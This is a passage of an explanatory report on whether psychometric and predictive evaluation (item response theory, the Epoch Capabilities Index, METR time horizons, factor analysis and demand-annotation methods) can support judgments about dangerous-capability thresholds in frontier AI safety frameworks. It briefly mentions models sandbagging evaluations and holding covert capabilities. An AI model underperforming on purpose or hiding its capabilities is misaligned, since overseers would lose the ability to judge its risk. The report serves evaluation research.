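# Can Psychometric and Predictive Evaluation Support Dangerous-Capability Thresholds?

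## What must a dangerous-capability threshold judgment establish?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models test each new one for a few abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or automating AI research. For each ability, the developer sets a capability threshold in advance, which is the level at which it will require stronger safeguards or a halt. Regulators can set thresholds too. Someone then has to judge whether each new model has reached one.

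Tests supply much of the evidence for these judgments, and most tests report the share of questions an AI model answered correctly. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures traits nobody can observe directly, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the underlying ability, often on the same scale as the difficulty of each question. Researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere have applied these methods to AI systems and added ways to predict whether a particular system will succeed at a particular task. Whether these methods help with dangerous capabilities depends first on what a threshold judgment has to show.

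### How developers word their thresholds

Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, named six companies that had one: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum, each framework specifies capabilities that would carry intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, including the Frontier Safety Framework that covers Google DeepMind's models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording shows the difficulty evaluators face.

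In biology, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a lower threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and to deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a near twin at the level OpenAI labels High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom it would otherwise have to recruit. That wording dates from May 2026. A month earlier, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude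 Mythos Preview, the company had conceded that on a very literal reading many existing models already gave the "significant help" described in the older text. (A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model.)

OpenAI's higher cybersecurity level, Critical, covers a model that can use tools to find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human guidance. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, but the company kept Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's hacking skill, and noted in the card that the policy had not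 required this.

The thresholds for automated AI research are the hardest to define precisely. Anthropic considers its own met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the second case, Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Twice that rate means two such years of progress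 in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input need not bring twice the progress.

A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement in two ways, either by being a superhuman research agent or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

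No test score corresponds directly to what these thresholds require. The biology thresholds depend on the difference between what people could do with the model and without it. The research thresholds require comparing the actual pace of progress with a pace that nobody can observe any more, then identifying the cause of any difference. Anthropic rewrote its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

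### Can, cannot and soon will

Developers make three different claims when they judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim that a model *can* do something is the easiest to prove. One success is enough, provided the model did not find the answer in its training data and the tester did not do the difficult part. Such a success still counts even if the rest of the testing was poor. But thresholds require a broader claim. A single working exploit shows that a model can break one system, while OpenAI's threshold refers to many.

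The claim that a model *cannot* do something covers every prompt, tool and number of attempts within an attacker's reach, so no finite set of failures can prove it. An evaluator can at best put an upper bound on performance, and that bound is only as reliable as the elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation, further training or a scaffold (software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts). When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on biology, it used a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, gave it search and specialist tools, and rewrote prompts after studying the failures. On the automated tests, it reported the highest score from any version.

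Even careful developers can fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. In the Mythos Preview card, it reported that late in the process it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities.

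Evaluators often support a claim that a model cannot do a harmful task, H, with a rule-out test. The test uses an easier task, T, that anyone able to do H could also do, so a model that cannot do T cannot do H. This argument fails if there is a route to the harm that avoids T, or if the model could have done T had the testers tried harder. A model that passes T may or may not be able to do H, so the evaluator needs a harder T. Once models score near the top of every available rule-out test, the tests are saturated, and the developer can no longer use them to argue that its model is safe, although the scores do not prove that the model is dangerous.

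OpenAI was in that position in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitored all agentic use of the model for risky actions. For more than three weeks it could assert neither "can" nor "cannot", and it acted as if the answer might be "can". On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute and reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself. The company released the model two days after its finding,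 with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

The claim that a later model *soon will* do something is a forecast, and no test of a current model can settle it. Developers need forecasts because safeguards take months to build. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently but that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

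In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met on the basis of a forecast. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), cites "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A system card from the day before had stated that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the research is heading. Five days before the filing, however, the independent evaluator METR had reviewed the models Anthropic had in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

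### Safety cases and inability arguments

A judgment about a threshold is usually one step in a longer argument, such as a safety case, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for hazardous technologies such as nuclear plants and railways. They break a top-level claim into smaller claims and attach evidence to each, so that a critic can see which parts the conclusion depends on.

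The simplest safety case for an AI model contains an inability argument, the claim that the model cannot do the harmful thing even if someone tries to make it. While that claim holds, the developer need not show that its safeguards work or that the model has good intentions, but once it fails, the safety case depends on those other claims. In its policy, Anthropic expects this progression for the risk that a model sabotages the company's own work. It writes that an early case may "rely heavily on capability limitations" and that later ones will have to add monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

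The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims. The first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is a probabilistic form of an inability argument. Several others concern how likely a model is to be misaligned and how likely safeguards are to contain the harm. The report also lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

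### How developers reach a judgment now

The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough order for evaluations. A developer can begin by using ordinary benchmarks to compare the new model with one already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, the evaluation stops. If not, evaluators look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think an attacker needs and lacks, and test whether the model supplies it. This is the rule-out test again. If no bottleneck remains, they simulate a large part of the threat from end to end. The Forum adds that in practice these steps often overlap or run in parallel.

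The later steps need people. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous help and rate its answers. In an uplift trial, experimenters measure how well people do a task with and without the model's help. This design comes closest to the comparison in the biology thresholds. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had experts compare the model's scientific help with that of sources and specialists of differing caliber, and asked biology PhDs to construct catastrophic scenarios with its assistance. No participant produced a plan free of critical flaws. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the upper biology threshold, citing its weakness in strategic judgment and open-ended scientific reasoning.

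The company wrote that it was hard to be confident either way about the lower biology threshold, and applied the safeguards regardless. That was a reasonable response to a measurement problem, but only a developer that already has the safeguards can take this approach.

The threshold for automated AI research was harder to judge. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had saturated many of Anthropic's most concrete, objectively scored tests. This left the company with performance trends, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". Alongside task-based tests, the card includes the results of a staff survey, examples in which the model fell short of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and a trend line from an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic found that the model's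 gains were above the earlier trend but attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

In February, Anthropic had already warned about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and called for assessments more subjective than it would like. Staff who work with a model every day may well notice weaknesses that no fixed test covers. But outsiders cannot reproduce their impressions, and it is hard to say what survey result would have required the opposite conclusion.

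Company officials make the final decision. At Anthropic, subject experts write up the findings on a new model, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, makes the final determination. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations on safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee.

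### From pass or fail to an overall view of risk

Anthropic has changed what it asks of these officials. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. A test result therefore had a fixed consequence, at least on paper. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying the tests in advance, because tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be triggered too early. It asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold.

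The third version, released in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes capabilities, threats and safeguards together, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

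The rewritten policy keeps the thresholds. Anthropic must still discuss in each report whether it believes it has crossed them, and crossing the AI research threshold can trigger a mandatory outside review if the public version of the report leaves out too much. But crossing a threshold now has fewer automatic consequences. Anthropic dropped its fixed lists of controls for future models, which it found "overly rigid", and a developer should now make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic also presents the strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to meet them alone. It reasons that if one careful company paused, the least careful could set the pace. Relying on an overall argument leaves more room for judgment than a pass mark did, so the quality of the underlying measurements matters more.

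Developers already rely on an informal version of the psychometric idea when they compare a new model with an old one on general benchmarks. As the Forum explains, they assume that foundational skills correlate with performance in specialized domains, so they don't have to test every hazardous skill. They are assuming a latent ability, a quantity inferred from a pattern of successes and failures, without the statistics needed to check the assumption. A fitted statistical model might show how far a system's ability is from the level that the relevant tasks require, which a developer cannot learn from a list of passed rule-out tests. It might also produce the forecasts that Anthropic could not make in 2024. It would not settle what counts as significant help to a novice, and it would add little where strong safeguards are already in place. It would be most useful in cases like the AI research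 threshold in April 2026, when no informative scored tests remained but the developer still had to make a decision.

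## How do psychometric models estimate an ability from test results?

A percentage score depends on the test as much as on the AI model that takes it. Replacing the easiest questions with harder ones might lower a model's score from 60% to 30% with no change in its abilities. Percentages are also useless for comparing two models when a test is far too hard or far too easy for both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, although the second was substantially more capable. Two much later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

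Long before AI researchers faced this problem, examiners needed comparable grades for students who took different exams. Many testing bodies now use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models in which the chance of success on an item (a single question or task) depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty.

### The two-parameter model

One common version of IRT describes each item with two numbers:

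P(success) = sigmoid(a(θ − b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Theta (θ) stands for the test-taker's ability. An item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale, and a test-taker whose ability equals that difficulty has a 50% chance of passing the item. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability.

An AI model with θ = 1 has about an 18% chance of passing an item with a = 1.5 and b = 2, because the quantity inside the sigmoid is 1.5 × (1 − 2) = −1.5. With the same a, the model would pass an item with b = 1 half the time and an item with b = 0 about 82% of the time. If the hardest item, with b = 2, had a discrimination of only a = 0.5, the model would pass it about 38% of the time. Stronger models would also have less of an advantage on that item, so the result would be weaker evidence of a model's ability.

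An analyst starts with only a table of results, with a row for each AI model, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for success or failure. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together make this table most probable. An item that only the strongest models pass gets a high difficulty (b). An item gets a high discrimination (a) if success on it closely tracks success on the rest of the test.

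When two AI models take the same items, the two-parameter model weights each success by the item's discrimination and not by its difficulty. Difficulty matters when the AI models have taken different items, which is also when raw percentages are most misleading.

These estimates depend on the assumption that a single ability explains the whole pattern of results. They also require that, once a model's ability is known, its success on one item doesn't help predict its success on another. Ten near-copies of one question violate this second assumption. The formula counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence, though together they provide little more evidence than one question would.

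### How precisely a test measures

Fisher information measures how much one response reveals about θ. In the two-parameter model it equals a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. It peaks at P = 0.5, when the outcome is hardest to predict. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The figures below are for the model with θ = 1 and items with a = 1.5.

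| Item difficulty (b) | Chance of success | Information per item | Standard error from 20 such items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.34 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.006 | 3.0 |

Analysts often set the scale so that the abilities in their sample have a standard deviation of 1. An error of 3 on that scale covers almost every model in the sample, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from twenty items that are four units too hard. Reducing the error to 0.3 would take about 2,000 such items. Items that are four units too easy are just as uninformative. In general, an evaluator learns little about ability in a range where the test has no items.

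For dangerous capabilities, a developer may want only an upper bound on a model's ability, and a test that the model fails completely can provide one. Suppose a model fails all twenty items of a rule-out test. A model whose ability matched the items' difficulty would do so about one time in a million, so the evaluator can be confident that this one is weaker, but can't tell by how much. With a = 1.5, a model two units below the items would fail them all 38% of the time, and a model four units below would do so 95% of the time. Because a zero score is consistent with both a wide safety margin and a much narrower one, it is a poor basis for forecasting when a later model will cross the threshold. To measure the margin, the evaluator needs easier items that the model sometimes passes.

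### Adaptive testing

An evaluator can skip items far from a model's level because they add almost no information about its ability. Computerized adaptive testing starts with a mid-range estimate of θ and gives the model the item that is most informative at that estimate. The software updates the estimate after each response and picks the next item, continuing until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough. An analyst must already have estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from other models' responses.

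Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the procedure to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and looked for the smallest number of items that would rank the ten with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items needed with adaptive testing | Correlation from adaptive testing | Correlation from as many random items |
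|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.82 (at 3,000) | 0.97 (at 3,000) |

The paper reports that adaptive selection needs roughly 100 times fewer items on benchmarks where discrimination varies widely between items. That is a fair midpoint of a very wide range. The reduction was more than 900-fold on AIR-Bench, a collection of adversarial prompts, and about 16-fold on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Discrimination also varied widely on SafetyBench, but random selection reached the target there with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had not reached it after 3,000.

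Much of the saving comes from redundancy in the benchmarks. On WMDP-Bio, 78 questions drawn at random ranked the models nearly as well as 78 carefully chosen ones. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets of questions to give every model. These are easier to use than adaptive selection and performed almost as well on several benchmarks.

WMDP-Bio, where a correct answer counts as unsafe, is the most relevant of the six benchmarks for threshold judgments. The others mainly measure whether a model behaves safely, not what it is able to do. Spagliardi and colleagues also measured success by the ranking of models, and a developer can rank ten models correctly without knowing how far the best one is from a threshold. Six items would give only a rough estimate of that distance. Still, adaptive testing could save a lot of work where each item needs hours of computation or an expert to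 grade it. The study covered only single responses, so it remains unclear whether the savings extend to long tasks with tools.

They also found that IRT can separate models with similar scores near the top of a test. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. These differences should be interpreted with some caution, because the information formula implies that estimates are least precise when a model passes almost every item.

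### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same mathematics can place whole benchmarks on a scale. Ho and colleagues, who work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, used this formula for the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = sigmoid(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope reflects how widely the questions within a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes models from failing most of them to passing most of them.

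The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Even if an old model and a recent one share no benchmarks, an analyst can compare them through a model released between them that shares a benchmark with each.

The formula does not determine the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The analyst therefore has to fix two points arbitrarily. In the published version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI explains that differences between models on this scale are meaningful, but a single value is not. An ECI of 155 puts a model somewhat above GPT-5. Judging whether such a model could help an amateur make a weapon would require separate evidence linking the scale to that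 task.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of the slope by comparing two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a machine learning test with a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is much better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

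Precision depends on where a model falls on the curve, as it does with single items. In an example from the essay *A benchmark is a sensor*, calculated with Epoch's code, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would determine a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while 95% would determine it only to within about 4. The calculation assumes equal noise at every score, which the essay describes as a poor fit near the extremes, so the contrast matters more than the exact figures.

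The current index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero, and corrects for known errors in the questions. If a model has several results on a benchmark from different settings, such as more or less thinking time, Epoch uses the highest. Epoch also requires each model to have at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores outside that range carry little information. A model that scored above 0.9 on nearly every benchmark would therefore have no ECI until someone built harder tests.

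Ho and colleagues originally looked for the single set of values with the smallest squared errors. Epoch later switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Epoch now reports the average of each model's plausible capability values, with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their positions are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

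The post *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies a weakness in the new method. The Bayesian model cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. This arbitrary choice of cutoff can change the results, because on a logistic curve, going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 91%.

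Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are weak for a related reason. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty, because few models have scored well on them yet and most of the data lie on the flat part of the curve. This is a problem for monitoring dangerous capabilities, since the hardest tests have the least certain positions on the scale. Anthropic has used an internal version of the index, the AECI, in judging its AI research threshold.

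### METR's time horizon

In the ECI, difficulty is whatever best explains the AI models' scores. METR takes difficulty from people. It times skilled humans on each task, or asks a researcher to estimate the time if no human has finished it, and then finds the length of task on which an AI model succeeds half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

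P(success) = sigmoid(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task and h is the AI model's 50% time horizon. This is the two-parameter formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the slope, β, varies by AI model instead of by task. Because the difficulties come from human times and not from the AI models' results, METR can fit each AI model separately, and a new release does not change the results of older ones.

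The slope, β, determines how much shorter a model's time horizon becomes when the required success rate is above 50%. If h is the 50% time horizon, the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

METR's suite has about 230 tasks in some 80 families, and models typically attempt each task eight times. METR gives tasks from large families less weight, to avoid counting near-copies as independent evidence. None of the tasks takes a human more than 30 hours. In March 2026 the top model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, close enough to the length of the suite's longest tasks that minor analysis choices affected the estimate. When METR reran the fit after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's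 results had improved. The occasional failures on these short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which produced a longer horizon.

METR found that other choices had effects of similar size. Dropping the publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a handful of AI research tasks on which the model had done very well. Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Estimates made with reasonable alternatives mostly stayed within the published error bars, which often span a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics.

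The time scale is easier to interpret than the ECI because people can picture a 12-hour task. Its weakness is that it assumes tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers some support for this assumption. It fitted the two-parameter model to AI results alone and found that the estimated difficulties rose linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in log time horizons.

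However, the relationship varies by field. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons for math and software were fairly similar, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence about horizons in a field where nobody has measured them.

Forecasts require still more care. The analysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four Bayesian IRT models to METR's results, each with a different shape for progress over time. All four matched past results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The time horizon gives a forecaster a better-measured starting point, but choosing the curve remains a matter of judgment.

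### Factor analysis

The ECI and the time horizon each compress a model's abilities into one number. Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many numbers are needed to describe the data. They start from the correlations between test scores and look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would produce those correlations. A test's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. If a single factor explains the link between two tests, and their loadings are 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When a group of tests, such as coding tests, correlate with each other more than these products predict, researchers add a second factor.

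AI test scores tend to rise together, so a single factor can explain much of the variation in them, but the differences it leaves unexplained are partly systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a geography test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer who relied only on the general score would have missed these differences, and could likewise miss an unusual strength in one hazardous area.

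When a model has several factors, an analyst can usually rotate the axes without changing how well they fit the data, and the names of the factors are a matter of interpretation. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends the ECI to four dimensions, labeled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved the dates at which AI would overtake various groups of humans by a few months to years.

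### Why the models and items in the sample matter

Factors also depend on which AI models the researcher includes. Suppose the score on each of two tests is the sum of a general ability and a separate skill that only that test requires, and each separate skill has a variance of 1. In a sample that runs from tiny models to the largest, general ability might have a variance of 4. The two scores then correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, and a single factor seems to explain nearly all the variation in scores. If the researcher includes only the leading models and the variance of general ability shrinks to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.2. The researcher would then conclude that the abilities are mostly separate, even though the tests and the skills are the same. Threshold judgments usually concern the leading models, while the evidence for a strong general factor tends to come from broad samples.

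IRT should in principle do better. If the two-parameter model were exactly right, an analyst could calibrate an item on weak or strong models and get the same difficulty, apart from a shift or stretch of the scale. Real AI models break this assumption. For example, a question whose answer has leaked into recent training data is hard for old models and trivial for new ones, and a long calculation becomes easy for any model that can run code. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore warn against treating their estimates of difficulty and discrimination as intrinsic properties of the items. Their samples were also small. For WMDP-Bio they had 29 models and set aside ten each time, so they had to estimate two parameters for each question from 19 responses.

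The choice of test items matters as much. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from math or software benchmarks alone. A model might have an ECI of 155 overall and 160 in math. Epoch had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks because the general index contained almost none, so a high general ECI is only indirect evidence of hacking ability. Epoch also fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so a model's score can change when others are added, even if its own results stay the same.

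This is a problem for capability thresholds because the model being judged is often the one least like the calibration sample. Researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere have tried to reduce the dependence on that sample by scoring each item's demands on a fixed rubric, regardless of which models pass it.

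## How are ability profiles built, and how well do they predict success on single tasks?

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of a sample of AI models, so it can't help an evaluator predict whether a particular system will succeed at a new task that no model has attempted. José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke, John Burden and colleagues, many of them at the University of Cambridge and the Universitat Politècnica de València, have worked for several years on an alternative. They examine what a task demands, estimate how much of each demand a system can meet, and compare the two.

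Their most developed method is ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The headline scores changed by no more than 0.002 between the two. The more important change is in the *Nature* supplement, which adds other annotators and several simpler methods for comparison, making ADeLe's advantage easier to judge.

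### Predictable AI and assessors

The group calls its broader aim "predictable AI". Some of the same researchers coined the term in an earlier paper, where they argued that when mistakes have serious consequences, being able to predict a system's errors matters more than a slightly better average performance with unpredictable errors. If people can tell beforehand which tasks a system will fail, they can do those tasks themselves and safely use it for the rest, even if it fails one time in five. They can't do this with a system that fails one time in ten with no discernible pattern.

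People are bad at this kind of prediction. Zhou and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini's finding that people did only marginally better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. Other studies they review found that people overestimate what language models will do next, particularly larger models in high-stakes settings, and that human predictions get less reliable as the systems improve. These findings are a reason to check staff impressions of a model against other evidence when a threshold judgment relies on them.

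Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed using an assessor, a separate model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed on a particular item. The analyst collects the system's successes and failures on a test and trains the assessor to estimate the probability of success from a description of each item. The assessor doesn't need to be able to solve the items. In one study that the supplement describes, a small language model learned to predict a larger one's results well enough to screen out nearly half of its failures. In another, assessors predicted performance on more than 100 tasks better than the language models' own confidence did.

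Pacchiardi and colleagues then built PredictaBoard, a benchmark that scores a language model and its assessor together. A slightly less accurate model can rank higher if its errors are easier to predict, which a conventional leaderboard would not take into account.

Most of these assessors rely on opaque features of an item's text, such as embeddings (lists of numbers that encode the meaning of words), and they do much worse on kinds of task that were missing from their training data. This is often a problem when evaluating dangerous capabilities, because few developers have a large record of successes and failures on the hazardous task itself.

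### Inferring abilities from annotated demands

In 2023, Burden, Cheke, Hernández-Orallo and others instead specified how much of each ability each item required, then used Bayesian inference to find which combinations of abilities would best explain a system's results.

In an invented example, a system's vision and navigation are each either weak (level 1) or strong (level 3), and all four combinations are equally likely at first. The system passes an item 90% of the time if both abilities meet the item's demands, and 10% of the time otherwise. It first fails an item that demands level 2 in both. This lowers the probability that both abilities are strong from 25% to about 4%, and raises the probability of each other combination to about 32%. The system then passes an item that demands level 2 vision and no navigation, which raises the probability of strong vision with weak navigation to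 75%. From these results, the analyst can predict that the system has about a 23% chance of passing an item that demands only level 2 navigation.

A percentage score would have shown only one pass and one failure. The Bayesian model identifies the probable cause of the failure and predicts performance on an item nobody has tried. The drawback is that experts have to design a model of the abilities involved and annotate every item by hand.

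Educational testing has a related tool, the linear logistic test model, which dates from 1973. It computes an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its demands:

b = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Each q measures how much of one demand the item contains, and each w, estimated from test results, measures how much that demand adds to difficulty. The analyst can therefore calculate a difficulty for a new item. But the model represents each test-taker by a single ability, and the weights, like the results of a factor analysis, depend on the sample of test-takers. ADeLe also uses annotated demands, but a language model annotates them, and the method does not rely on a population of test-takers.

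### The eighteen scales

ADeLe describes each item on 18 demand scales. Eleven cover general abilities, which the preprint called "primordial" and the *Nature* version calls "elemental":

- attention and search
- verbal comprehension
- verbal expression
- forming concepts and abstractions
- identifying relevant information
- critical thinking
- recognizing what one knows and doesn't know
- modeling other minds
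- logical reasoning
- quantitative reasoning
- spatial reasoning

Five more cover knowledge, with one each for the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and one for everyday knowledge. The abilities come from a taxonomy that Hernández-Orallo helped design from work in human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Earlier researchers had used it only to mark whether a task needed an ability at all.

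The last two scales measure things that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item, or something like it, has appeared in books or on the internet, where a model may have memorized it. Volume reflects the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. For example, an item that requires ten correct answers to easy additions is harder than an item with one such addition, but it demands no more quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also record a nineteenth number, unguessability, which is the chance that a guess is wrong (75% for a question with four options).

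Each of the 18 scales has a rubric describing levels 0 to 5+, with three example items for every level. In the classic false-belief test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This item might be at level 4 for modeling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The levels are logarithmic. In principle, an item is at level *l* if a group of 10^*l* people would have more than a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it. By that definition, about a quarter of people could answer a level 1 item, about 3 in 1,000 a level 3 item, and about 3 in 100,000 a level 5 item. However, the annotators assign levels using the wording of the rubrics, not counts of how many people pass.

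### How far annotators agree

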